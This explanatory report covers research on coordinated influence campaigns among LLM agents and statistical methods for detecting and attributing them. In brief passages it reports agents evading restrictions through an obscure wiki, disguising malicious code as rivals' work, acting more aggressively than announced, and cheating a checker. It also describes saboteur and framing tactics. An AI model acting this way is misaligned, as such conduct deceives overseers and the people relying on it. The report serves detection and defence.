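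Two measures show how closely the campaign agents worked together. Network density is the share of possible links between them that they actually used:

density = ordered pairs in which one agent commented on or re-shared the other / all ordered pairs

Ten agents form 90 ordered pairs, so a density of 0.74 means about 67 links. The other measure compares what two agents re-shared. The researchers turned each agent's re-shares into a list of weights, *a* and *b*, in which a post counts for less if many agents shared it, and calculated

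similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 0 if the two agents re-shared nothing in common and 1 if their weighted lists match. The 2025 version of the study had three runs per condition, while the version that Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) presented at The Web Conference under the same title had ten.

| Measure | Common goal | Teammate awareness | Collective decision-making | Ordinary agents |
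|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network density, 3 runs | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | Not reported |
| Network density, 10 runs | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45 to 0.47 |
| Similarity of re-shared posts, 3 runs | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of re-shared posts, 10 runs | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of original posts, 10 runs | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.64 |

In the first column, agents that had never seen a list of teammates still had far more similar re-sharing patterns than ordinary agents, and 83% of their re-shares were of one another's posts. A common aim and a common hashtag were enough to produce both results. High similarity among visitors to a society is therefore weak evidence that they know of one another, let alone that they have met to plan.

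### Why a list of teammates did nearly as much as planning

Orlando and colleagues conclude that telling agents who shares their goal can produce almost as much coordination as letting them deliberate. They attribute this to agents learning from one another through the public feed. An agent that knew its teammates could recognise their posts, see which ones had done well, and copy or promote them. The agents' stated reasons fit this account. One re-shared a post because several teammates had already engaged with it, and another repeated a message that had won support earlier.

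However, the prompt in the teammate-awareness condition contained both a list of teammates' names and an order to coordinate, described as "not optional". The experiment therefore shows their combined effect. Measuring the effect of the names alone would require another condition with the list but no order to coordinate.

The small size of the group also made planning look less useful than it might be, because teammates who knew one another used about 80 of their 90 possible links even without planning. The 2026 version includes a larger test with 500 agents, 100 of them campaigners, where density was far below its ceiling, at 0.028, 0.044 and 0.048 in the three conditions. The list and the order still accounted for 80% of the total rise in density. They accounted for less of the rise in agents promoting the same posts, about 38% in the ten-run experiment and 33% in the larger test. Agents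 with a list could find and support one another, but planning did more to get them to promote the same posts.

A judge who searches for a headquarters may miss a campaign that has none. Five visiting traders with no private channel may still be running a campaign if each knows who the others are and can watch what they say in public. The evidence would then be in their prompts and memory files.

### What the campaign achieved

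Better-coordinated campaigners got more re-shares from ordinary agents but did not reach a more diverse audience. Ordinary agents re-shared each campaign post 0.75 times on average when the campaigners had a common goal, 1.02 times when they knew their teammates, and 1.19 times when they also planned. Comments stayed at about 0.33 per post. Audience diversity, which measures how evenly a campaigner's interactions were spread across ordinary agents, was 0.624, 0.616 and 0.613 in the three conditions (higher means more even).

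Agents that already agreed with the campaign took up its hashtag fastest. In the 2025 version, more than 80% of them had used it after seeing ten campaign posts, while opponents needed to see many more. As Orlando and colleagues point out, using a hashtag doesn't imply agreement, so even the opponents who used it weren't necessarily persuaded.

These results are less certain than the ones on coordination. The later version of the study reports ten runs instead of three, but its averages for hashtag use, re-shares per post and audience diversity are identical to those in the earlier version, so they may still come from the original three runs.

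The study also doesn't show whether agents would start a campaign unprompted, because the researchers set the aim. Campaigners made up a fifth of the population, a much larger share than in real operations, and no moderator could remove them. The ordinary agents had opinions but no shared property, rules or leaders. A rival society would have all three, and its members might be more suspicious of ten enthusiastic strangers.

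### The forecast of malicious swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) makes the best-known argument that such campaigns will become a serious threat. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying what they say, adapt to responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

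Schroeder and colleagues start their argument from the limits of human labour. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran an influence operation on Twitter. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the agency failed, because it also wanted to spread distrust. But its staff could run only so many accounts and test only so many messages. Agents could keep thousands of personas active around the clock, write differently for each community and quickly drop messages that don't work. Because each persona would write its own text, methods that look for copied posts would miss many of the personas.

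The harm that carries over most directly to agents is false consensus. A crowd can judge better than an expert, but only if its members judge independently. Suppose a society thinks there is a 0.1 chance that a supplier's grain is rotten, and that a trader is four times as likely to report rot if it is real. Each independent report multiplies the odds by four:

odds after n reports = (0.1 / 0.9) × 4ⁿ

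One report raises the probability to 0.31, and three independent reports raise it to 0.88. If all three traders are repeating one story, the society has only one report, and the probability should stay at 0.31. A campaign that hides the common source can raise it to 0.88 without adding evidence. A campaign can also borrow a member's reputation. If a respected member passes on the story, listeners may judge it by that member's record, even though the member has checked nothing.

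Schroeder and colleagues distinguish documented evidence from their own forecasts. The documented evidence includes deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and laboratory studies in which language models shifted deeply held beliefs. Their article describes no operation that meets its full definition of a swarm. Orlando and colleagues have since added some evidence on coordination, but only in simulation. Schroeder and colleagues forecast damage ranging from mass harassment to the collapse of trust in elections. They call these pathways "conditional claims" and think they are most likely where platforms reward engagement and do little to check who is speaking. They also describe forces that could limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets.

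The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network is unusual among documented cases because its intended audience seems to be software. It publishes the same articles on hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the sites mainly serve the programs that collect text for training language models. This kind of campaign can take effect only after developers retrain a model, but an entry in a document shared by a society of agents could have an effect as soon as a member reads it.

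Schroeder and colleagues also warn that some operators may welcome discovery, because exposure makes people doubt genuine speakers too. Catching a few false traders may therefore not end the harm, and the operators may even have planned for them to be caught.

### Saboteurs in a marketplace

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested sabotage in a population that depended on trade. Eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, traded for 200 rounds. Each agent could make one of three goods. Making a unit reduced the agent's payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other goods raised it by 3. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one unit of each other good therefore earned 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. Agents could message their neighbours privately or everyone publicly, and they could cheat by taking goods without delivering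 their own.

The number of saboteurs rose to 4 in round 51, 8 in round 101 and 16 in round 151, when they made up nearly half the market. In the first series of runs, they followed a fixed script and always cheated. In the second, they were language-model agents, and Ng and Shen wrote six successive versions of their instructions to find the most damaging one. The market in the second series had a neutral mediator, and if both sides handed a trade to it, neither could cheat.

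The second to fifth versions did little harm, lowering honest agents' total gains by 2.4% to 6.7% compared with the scripted saboteurs. Ng and Shen think general disinformation failed because honest agents trusted the public record of trades over unverified claims. The sixth version lowered gains by 13.3%. Its saboteurs mentioned real trades and added accusations about a partner's motives, which nobody could check. They also made many attractive offers that ended in cheating. In rounds 51 to 100, honest agents traded with one another 1,367 times, compared with 1,912 times when the saboteurs were scripted.

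A judge might find no provable lie in these messages, as with the uncheckable claims in the code reviews. The accurate part made the rest more credible.

The 13.3% figure compares two kinds of saboteur. It doesn't measure how much honest agents lose by being attacked, because Ng and Shen did not run the mediated market for 200 rounds without saboteurs. The first 50 rounds, before any saboteurs arrived, give a rough baseline. Honest agents gained 359 each on average in those rounds, which would come to 1,436 over 200 rounds. The strongest attack left them with 1,350, about 6% less. With the scripted saboteurs they reached 1,556, which is above the baseline, perhaps because they were still learning to trade in the first 50 rounds.

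Chance could account for much of this. Each version was run only once, and the first set of saboteurs appeared to *raise* honest agents' gains by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that these saboteurs acted as extra trading partners, but the increase could also be random variation. If so, chance alone can produce a change as large as the main result. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the accusations from that of the false offers. The researchers chose the campaign's aim and revised its strategy between runs, so the study is better evidence of which messages do damage than of agents discovering those messages for themselves.

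### Opponents with interests of their own

The ordinary agents in these experiments were not trying to defeat the campaigners. In games between rivals, the two sides try to defeat each other, but each side is usually a single agent.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven powers compete for territory, negotiate and often betray one another. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Qwen3 model to play it, rewarding the model mainly for winning territory, and looked for habits that changed during training. A language model that summarised the games suggested that the player had begun offering pacts to powers it secretly planned to attack, but a later test didn't support this. When Yan and colleagues told model judges about the supposed habit, the judges did not become reliably better at telling early games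 from late ones (p = 0.653). The test may have been unfair, because the judges saw extracts of only 250 tokens, a couple of paragraphs at most, which could easily include the pact but not the plan.

Other habits passed the same test, including asking questions to gather intelligence and proposing to divide the map into separate areas. The questions resemble the stage of a campaign in which agents study their audience. However, the training also gave players a small bonus for each message sent during movement phases, so frequent messages weren't necessarily a sign of scheming.

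Simulated crises between states give clearer evidence of how a rival can exploit trust. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models managed nuclear crises, and each turn they announced an intended action before choosing a real one. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72% to 75% of the time, while Gemini did so 50% of the time. Claude was reliable at low levels of escalation, but once a crisis reached nuclear levels, 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced. Gemini exceeded its announcements at every level, so opponents couldn't learn when to trust it.

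A change of mind is a weaker explanation here than in the resource-and-war game, where a whole turn separated the announcement from the action. Here, Claude also acknowledged the strategy in its reasoning. A judge should therefore calculate a society's reliability separately for small and large matters, because a record of honest grain reports may make a later lie about an army believable, whether or not the society planned it.

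Opening a channel between rivals can also change their behaviour before they have said anything. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, two agents repeatedly chose whether to attack, and the game ended at the first attack. Of 80 games without messages, 52 ended in war, compared with 34 when the agents had a public message log. Wars in which both sides attacked fell from 27 to 7, while one-sided attacks rose from 25 to 27.

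Of the 34 wars, 33 began in the first round, before either agent could read the other's message, so in those wars no agent could have used soothing messages to catch a trusting opponent off guard. The prospect of talking seems to have made many agents hold back, and some of them then met an opponent that attacked anyway. A judge who found a friendly message next to a surprise attack could easily mistake the message for the reason the attack succeeded.

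### When the target has institutions

A society with many members and its own institutions can be harder to fool than a single leader, but a campaign may need to win over only a few members. If a council of nine is split five to four, changing the mind of one member of the majority reverses its decision, while changing thirty minds in a crowd that makes no joint decisions may have no effect. The influencers in *Project Sid* lowered tax payments only when the villagers could change the law. A campaigner studying the audience would therefore have most reason to ask about voters, record-keepers and mediators, and a judge should notice such questions.

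In Ng and Shen's first series, the same scripted saboteurs entered eight differently organised markets, which gives some idea of how institutions affect resistance to sabotage. The figures are honest agents' average gains over 50 rounds.

| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, no saboteurs | Rounds 151–200, 16 saboteurs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mediator | 359 | 407 | +13% |
| Binding contracts | 271 | 287 | +6% |
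| Regulator that fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 0% |
| Freedom to cut trading links | 339 | 336 | −1% |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | −8% |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | −10% |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | −11% |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 160 | −15% |

The mediator, which made cheating impossible in the trades it handled, did best. Punishing cheats afterwards worked badly, and markets with private punishment or formal complaints were already poor before any saboteur arrived. A judge who saw only the last 50 rounds might blame saboteurs for losses caused by the society's own rules. Each arrangement was run only once, so the order of the middle rows means little. The saboteurs cheated but did not try to persuade anyone, so the table is better evidence about sabotage than about propaganda.

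Institutions can themselves be captured. Reputation scores in this market started at 1, and each trade changed them by the rule

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest outcome

where a fair trade counts as 1 and cheating as 0. An agent that cheated five times in a row would still have a score of 0.59, and ten fair trades would bring it back to 0.86. If newcomers also start at 1, a saboteur arrives with the same score as a trader that has been honest for a hundred rounds. Agents could also see how many trades each partner had completed, which would help a careful one to tell them apart. But a society that relied on the score alone would be giving each new arrival a reputation it hadn't earned.

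The mediator was vulnerable in a different way, because the traders proposed and voted on its rules at the start, before the saboteurs arrived. If a rival's agents had joined earlier, they could have voted too, and one bad rule might have done more damage than many private accusations.

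## Detecting coordination and tracing who is behind it

Suppose thirty traders warn a society that its neighbour's grain is rotten. Each warning may read like an honest opinion, and checking the messages one by one may find nothing provably false. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) argues that coordinated influence can be visible only in the population as a whole. The judge therefore has to compare agents with one another. Most methods for doing this come from research on Twitter, where outsiders couldn't read anyone's private instructions. In a simulated population the judge can read them, but still needs a way to decide which of a thousand agents to investigate first.

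### From shared items to clusters

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard method, which is based on the assumption that genuine users act fairly independently. A surprising similarity between accounts therefore suggests coordination.

The judge first chooses something that members of a campaign might have in common, such as the forum entries they repeat, the traders they accuse or the minutes in which they post. Agents with too little activity to compare drop out. The judge then gives each item a weight for each agent:

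weight = times the agent shared the item × log₂(N / n)

Here N is the number of agents in the population and n is the number that shared the item. An item that every agent shares gets a weight of 0, because sharing it doesn't distinguish one agent from another. Each agent now has a list of weights, and the judge compares two agents' lists using cosine similarity, as Orlando and colleagues did for re-shared posts.

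Suppose 64 agents use a market forum. Of these, 32 share the daily price list, 16 share a weather notice and 4 share the story about rotten grain. Sharing the price list counts for log₂(64/32) = 1, sharing the weather notice for log₂(64/16) = 2 and sharing the story for log₂(64/4) = 4. Three of the agents behave as follows.

| Agent | Shares of price list | Shares of weather notice | Shares of grain story | Weighted list |
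|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | (3, 0, 4) |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0, 4) |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0 | (3, 2, 0) |

The similarity between A and B is (3 × 1 + 4 × 4) / (5 × 4.12) ≈ 0.92, where 5 is √(3² + 4²) and 4.12 is √(1² + 4²). The next table shows the effect of the weighting.

| Pair | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| A and C | 0.90 | 0.50 |
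| B and C | 0.67 | 0.20 |

Without weights, A looks slightly closer to C than to B, because A and C both often share a price list that half the population shares. Weighting makes the rare grain story count for more, and a threshold of 0.8 then leaves only the link between A and B.

In two of their case studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5% of links. This kind of threshold flags some links even when no agents are coordinating. The 64 agents on the forum form 2,016 pairs, so the top 0.5% would always contain about ten links.

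The last step is to look for groups. The simplest is a connected component, a set of agents joined by chains of links. One stray link can merge two unrelated groups, so a judge may prefer a stricter rule, such as requiring every member to have links to at least three others in the group.

Pacheco and colleagues warn that their method doesn't reveal intent. In one of their case studies, the largest cluster on a single day had 404 accounts posting identical sequences of hashtags. All of them used an app that posted messages to President Trump whenever someone died from gun violence. The posts had a common source, but the users had chosen to use the app.

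### Tests on known campaigns

Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, tested such methods on 49 million tweets. The data included state-backed campaigns from six countries, identified by Twitter, and ordinary users who discussed the same topics. The researchers measured success with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With thresholds from earlier research, the average AUC was between 0.47 and 0.61, depending on the behaviour compared. Tuning the thresholds raised the range to only 0.52 to 0.72.

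A different measure worked better. Instead of looking for a strong link to one other account, Luceri and colleagues looked for accounts that resembled many others, using eigenvector centrality:

x_i = (1/λ) Σ_j A_ij x_j

The score of account *i* is x_i, A_ij is 1 if accounts *i* and *j* have a link and 0 if they don't, and λ is a constant that makes all the scores consistent. An account scores highly if it has links to others that score highly. Applying this measure to a network that joined accounts linked by any of five behaviours gave an average AUC of 0.83. Combining behaviours helped because members of a campaign do different jobs. Rapid re-sharing connected only 11% of the accounts in the Egyptian and Emirati campaigns, while the combined network included 96%.

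These results depend on Twitter's list of campaign accounts, and Twitter didn't fully explain how it compiled the list. If it searched for similar accounts, the test would favour detectors that also search for similar accounts.

*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) records an episode of coordination among AI agents on Moltbook when at least *k* different agents act on the same post or comment within Δ minutes. About 98% of episodes lasted less than a day. Posts with such episodes had roughly 500% more early interactions than matched posts without them, but part of that gap arises because a post qualifies only if several agents act on it early. Mukherjee and colleagues caution that nobody has verified their labels and that coordination can be harmless.

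### Campaigns written by language models

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) ran the most useful test for agent populations. They inserted fictional campaigns into real data from 195 channels on Telegram, a messaging service where a channel broadcasts to its subscribers. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels, and a language model wrote all their posts. Each channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four campaign posts a day. Because the researchers had planted the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels were part of one.

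| Sign of coordination | Campaign that shows it | AUC | Campaign that avoids it | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | Channels copy one text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posts in the same two minutes | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar meaning within six hours | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One post a day, with vague claims | 0.87–0.94 |

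The first two signs are easy to avoid, since a language model can reword a message at almost no cost. The third uses a program that turns each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then applies cosine similarity. It worked even when half the channels wrote in English and half in Russian. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also had to allow for how much each channel wrote:

strength of a link = similar pairs of posts / √(posts by first channel × posts by second channel)

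Without this division, large news channels outranked the campaign, because channels that cover the same events inevitably publish many similar posts.

Even with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.94, the scores for the quiet campaigns would have been little help to an investigator. On average, at most one of the ten highest-scoring channels belonged to the campaign. The others were ordinary channels that happened to be very similar to one another.

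### When every agent runs on the same model

Antonakaki and Ioannidis then placed campaigns inside a simulated version of Telegram, with 100 ordinary channels run by one language model. The meaning detector, which had found the same kind of campaign perfectly in the real data, had an AUC of about 0.6 in the simulation. It had to flag more than half of the ordinary channels to catch 80% of the campaign channels.

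The campaign channels were harder to find partly because they published more cover posts, about 45 a day instead of 10. The larger cause was that the simulated channels looked coordinated even without a campaign. The typical one scored about 40 times higher for coordination than the typical real channel (6.1 against 0.14), because all the simulated channels read the same official news and wrote about it in the same model's style.

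The assumption that genuine users act independently therefore fails in such a population. The 18 agents that chose the same branch name in Anthropic's experiment are a small example. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used a single model, Qwen2.5-72B, which is old by late 2026, and gave its agents almost no memory. Agents with different histories or different models may be less alike.

A shared model can also make real coordination easier. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports a finding by Hayler and colleagues that advanced agents coordinate well with copies of their own model in simple games, but poorly with other models. Copies may be able to predict one another without exchanging messages, so a lack of private messages doesn't prove that the copies acted independently.

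A detector can also flag ordinary channels that a campaign has persuaded, so punishing every flagged channel would punish some of the campaign's victims. In each run of one simulated campaign, 15 ordinary channels repeated the campaign's claims in their own words when they could read its posts, and none did when they couldn't. The detector flagged 11 of these 15, compared with about half of the other ordinary channels.

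### Building a null comparison

The judge needs an estimate of how alike the agents would have been without a campaign. The best way to get one is to rerun the population with the same models, the same mix of personas, the same memories and the same news feed, removing only the suspected instruction or private channel. If nobody has found an instruction, the judge can replace the suspects with new agents that have the same model and persona but an honest goal. The feed matters as much as the model, because if only the agents in the original run read about a failed harvest, that news could explain any difference between the runs.

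The judge repeats this *m* times and counts the number of reruns, *b*, in which the agents are at least as alike as in the original. The p-value, the probability of a result this strong if there was no campaign, is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

Suppose ten visiting traders have an average similarity of 0.60. If the same ten places reach 0.60 in 2 of 99 reruns, p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. *Beyond node strengths* (2026), which tests links in similar networks, uses the simple proportion b/m, or 2/99 here. Adding one to both numbers keeps p above zero, since a limited number of reruns can't show that a result is impossible by chance. With this method, 19 reruns can't give a p-value below 0.05, so the judge needs more than that to go lower.

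When reruns are too expensive, the judge can run a permutation test by shuffling the existing records many times and measuring similarity after each shuffle. One version shuffles who shared which item, but only among agents with the same model, persona and feed. It should also preserve how active each agent was and how popular each item was. *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (2026) compares four null models that differ in what they preserve, and some ignore differences in the items' popularity. Under those models, two agents could appear to be coordinating because they both share the daily price list.

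Another version shuffles the agents' labels. Suppose ten agents have the same model, persona and feed, and three of them have just arrived from a neighbouring society. There are 120 ways to choose three agents from ten, so if the new arrivals are more alike than any of the other 119 trios, p = 1/120, or about 0.008.

This calculation is valid only if the judge chose the trio because of where it came from. If the judge chose it because its members looked alike, the result is meaningless, because some trio is always the most similar. To account for this, the judge would have to repeat the whole search after every shuffle and compare the original cluster with the tightest cluster found each time.

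Testing every pair causes a similar problem. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, so a cut-off of p = 0.05 would produce about 25,000 links by chance. The usual remedy, which *Beyond node strengths* applies, is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and keeps every link up to the largest rank *k* for which

p_k ≤ 0.05 × k / number of pairs

For one real link to pass alone, its p-value would have to be about 0.0000001, which would take around ten million shuffles to reach. Testing only a few groups that the judge has other reasons to suspect takes much less computation. The judge can also combine the evidence first. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) proposes a null model for several signs of coordination at once.

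A control group can overturn a striking result. An earlier study had reported strategic cooperation between the online campaigns of thirteen states. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, checked this claim by comparing campaign accounts with ordinary users who discussed the same topics at the same time. For replies and re-shares, they scored how suspicious it was for a user to engage with another state's accounts:

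score = (engagements with that state / all the user's engagements) × (engagements with that state / posts by that state)

The score is high when a user who does little else engages with a large part of a small campaign. Accounts run by Egypt and the United Arab Emirates seemed closely connected to Qatar's in the overall totals, but the comparison with ordinary users gave p-values of 0.49 for re-shares and 0.44 for replies. None of the 197 tests found significant evidence of cooperation between states. The tests could still have missed a handful of accounts working together, because they were designed to detect a general shift across many accounts. The results show that two rival societies' agents can seem to be working together when they are only interested in the same events.

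### Eighteen guilty agents and forty-nine innocent ones

Rare campaigns cause the same trouble for a detector as rare lies do for a model grader. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents belong to a campaign, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 20 × 0.90 = 18 campaign agents and 980 × 0.05 = 49 innocent ones, so

share of flagged agents that are guilty = 18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 0.27

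If half the population belonged to the campaign, the same detector would be right about 95% of the agents it flagged. When campaigners are rare, a second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's mistakes. If a second detector with the same error rates examined the 67 flagged agents, it would keep about 16 campaigners and 2 or 3 innocent agents, so about 87% of those left would be campaigners. But if both detectors react to the style of a shared model, the second may flag the same 49 innocent agents. Reading the suspects' private instructions is a better second check than another measure of similarity.

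*Agents in the Wild* (2026) found at least one sign of coordination in 3,734 of 27,270 agents (13.7%) on Moltbook. One sign was an agent replying to itself, which seems to have little to do with coordination. A more revealing sign was that 136 agent names posted an identical command to create a digital token, 2,411 times in total. Weighting all signs equally would make this group hard to distinguish from thousands of agents with weaker evidence of coordination.

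False alarms can also fall mostly on one side. In the real Telegram data, catching 80% of the members of one quiet campaign also led to wrongly flagging 16.6% of ordinary channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that this false-alarm rate was 27% for channels aligned with Iran and its allies, 2% for Palestinian and Arab channels, and zero for Israeli ones, although some of these groups were small. Channels that repeated the same sources were most at risk. If a society's traders all run on one model and relay its official bulletin, a detector may flag far more of them than of their rivals. The judge should therefore report the false-alarm rate separately for each society.

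### Acting alike, acting together and acting under orders

Showing that a society ordered its agents' behavior takes much more evidence than showing that the agents are similar, and this difference is easy to overlook. The table separates the three findings involved.

| Finding | Evidence for it | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agents acted alike | They are more alike than in matched reruns | The reruns left out something that only these agents had read |
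| The agents acted together | They exchanged messages and then matched their actions, and match less when a rerun blocks the messages | Ordinary conversation between friends or trading partners |
| A rival society directed them | An instruction from someone with authority in that society reached them before they acted and changed what they did | A forged instruction, or a member acting without permission |

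*Shared timing* is weak evidence of coordination on its own, because the software may wake many agents at once. Timing can still help show whether a person is prompting an agent. Many Moltbook agents wake at regular intervals, so Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, measured how regularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. A result below 0.5 suggested that the agent was following its own schedule, and a result above 1 suggested that a person was prompting it. By this measure, 15.3% of agents were autonomous and 54.8% were under human influence.

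A 44-hour shutdown provided a partial check, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% had irregular rhythms. Li takes this as confirmation, but it may show only that agents with attentive owners post irregularly. An agent that often wakes and decides not to post would also have an irregular rhythm. In Li's clearest case of common control, four accounts produced 32% of all comments, with their timing coordinated to within a second.

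Private messages are better evidence that agents acted together, but the judge may not know where to look for them. In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. Their task was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it. They used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. A judge who read only the channels the designers provided would have missed these posts.

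Agents given *common instructions* can behave similarly without coordinating, as in the condition where Orlando and colleagues' campaigners knew the goal but not who their teammates were. *Colosseum* (2026), a system for auditing collusion among language-model agents, separates the collusion specified in a prompt from the collusion measured in behaviour. The judge should also separate the two, because agents may ignore an order to collude or collude without one.

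To find who started a claim, the judge takes a message that makes it, finds the text in the sender's prompt that contained the claim, and repeats the search for whoever wrote that text. An earlier post can be a source only if it reached the later sender. To confirm the connection, the judge can rerun a copy of the sender without the text to see whether it still makes the claim.

Tracing a campaign only through posts marked as forwards would miss most of its spread. In the simulated Telegram, ordinary channels forwarded one campaign's posts only two to five times, but wrote 46 posts restating its claims in one run and 31 in the other.

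Tracing a story to a member of a rival society doesn't prove that the society was responsible for it. The member may have acted alone or believed the story. To hold the society responsible, a judge needs evidence of a vote, an order from a leader or a payment from common funds.

### How a third party could frame a society

A third society might try to make two others fight by framing one of them. The easiest method would be to post under stolen names. Li recounts that a security flaw in Moltbook once let outsiders post as any agent on the site. The third society could also run the same model as the society it wanted to blame, copy that society's phrases and post at its usual hours. It could plant a forged order in a shared document. A subtler method would be to feed the rotten-grain story to honest members of the framed society and let them spread it, so that the trail would pass through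 real members' accounts.

Agents have already tried simple forms of false attribution. Anthropic's competing agents, for example, disguised malicious code as one another's work. An account's apparent loyalties can also mislead. Pacheco and colleagues found six Twitter accounts that took turns using seven names, including one for and one against Donald Trump, apparently to collect donations from both sides.

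To weigh a piece of evidence, the judge should ask how likely it would be under each explanation:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the rival directed it) / P(evidence if a third party framed the rival)

Suppose it is equally likely that a rival directed a set of posts and that a competent third party framed the rival. The posts use the rival's usual phrases, which has a probability of 0.9 if the rival directed them and 0.8 if it was framed. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.1, so the probability that the rival was responsible rises only from 50% to 53%. Now suppose instead that the software's own records show a payment from the rival's treasury to the agents that posted. If that has a probability of 0.3 if the rival was responsible and 0.01 if it was framed, the ratio is 30 and the probability rises from 50% to 97%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why style,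 timing and account names are weak evidence when a third party can copy them.

The most reliable evidence is usually a record that no agent can edit, such as the software's log of which agent sent each message. A digital signature is weaker, because it shows which key signed the message but not who used it. Asking who benefited is weaker still, since a third society that sells to both sides may gain more from a conflict than either of them.

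### Reports from member agents

Members of a population may notice a campaign before any outside judge does. The clearest recent example is Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, summarised by Clark, in which about a hundred agents worked on a shared set of mathematics problems under instructions not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the automatic checker, and the trick spread through a library of accepted solutions. Some agents that had hesitated started cheating when they saw that the cheaters were winning.

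About a quarter of the agents refused and protested. They warned others privately, complained on the public board and sent reports to the organisers. Most of the rest never noticed the cheating. The protests didn't stop it, because nobody was reading the reports as they came in and the agents had no way to challenge or remove a false solution.

It is encouraging that so many agents objected without being told to police the others, but this was an easy case. The rule was explicit, the false solutions were in a library that everyone could read, and the cheaters were taking credit that the honest agents wanted. A rival society's campaign would probably be hidden and might not break any rule the members knew.

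Reports can also be malicious or mistaken. The saboteurs in Ng and Shen's market did the most damage with accusations that nobody could check. The agents that voted GPT-5 out of their game had misread its untidy spacing. A judge should ask what message or record a report is based on.

The number of reports can also help detect a campaign. Suppose 50 members see a real campaign, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. When there is no campaign, each has a 1% chance of reporting one.

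| Reports received | Probability with a campaign | Probability without one |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 92% | 39% |
| At least three | 46% | 1.4% |

A single report is weak evidence. Three independent reports are strong evidence, but three from copies of one model, or from agents that have read one another's complaints, may be only slightly stronger than one. To estimate how often agents report a campaign when there is one and when there isn't, the judge can plant a harmless mock campaign in some runs and none in others, then count the reports in each.

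The agents best able to report who ordered a campaign belong to the society running it, but they are also the least likely to do so, because their society gains from the campaign and may punish them for exposing it. If one of them does hand over a copy of the order, the judge should check it against the software's records, since a third party might forge such a document to frame that society.

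## Measuring what a campaign does to the society it targets

Proving that a rival ordered a campaign does not prove that the campaign did any harm. The thirty traders who warned of rotten grain may have reached nobody who buys grain, or the buyers may have heard the warning and kept buying. If buyers did stop, they may have had another reason, such as a good harvest at home. To measure the harm, the judge needs to know which members saw the message, what they came to believe, what they did next and whether their institutions still worked. The judge also needs an estimate of what would have happened without the campaign.

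### Reach, belief, action and institutions

*Reach* is the share of members that had the message in their prompt at least once. A warning on a forum page that no agent opened has no reach, however many times the traders posted it.

The judge can measure *belief change* by questioning copies of the members at fixed times, as with the senders of single statements. The logs of purchases, votes and contracts show *changed action* directly. *Damage to institutions* means that shared arrangements, such as a council or a market, work less well.

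In each case, the effect is a difference between two changes:

effect = change in the run with the campaign − change in the matched baseline

The table applies this to an invented example.

| Level | Measure | With the campaign | Without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Members with the story in their prompt | 0% → 60% | 0% → 0% | +60 points |
| Belief | Average probability that the grain is rotten, according to the copies | 0.10 → 0.35 | 0.10 → 0.15 | +0.20 |
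| Action | Weekly purchases from the neighbour | 80 → 50 | 80 → 70 | −20 |
| Institutions | Council votes that reach a decision | 90% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 0 |

The story reached most members, made them more suspicious and reduced trade, but it did not affect how well the council worked. Someone who looked only at the first column of figures would have blamed the traders for the council's small decline and for all 30 lost purchases.

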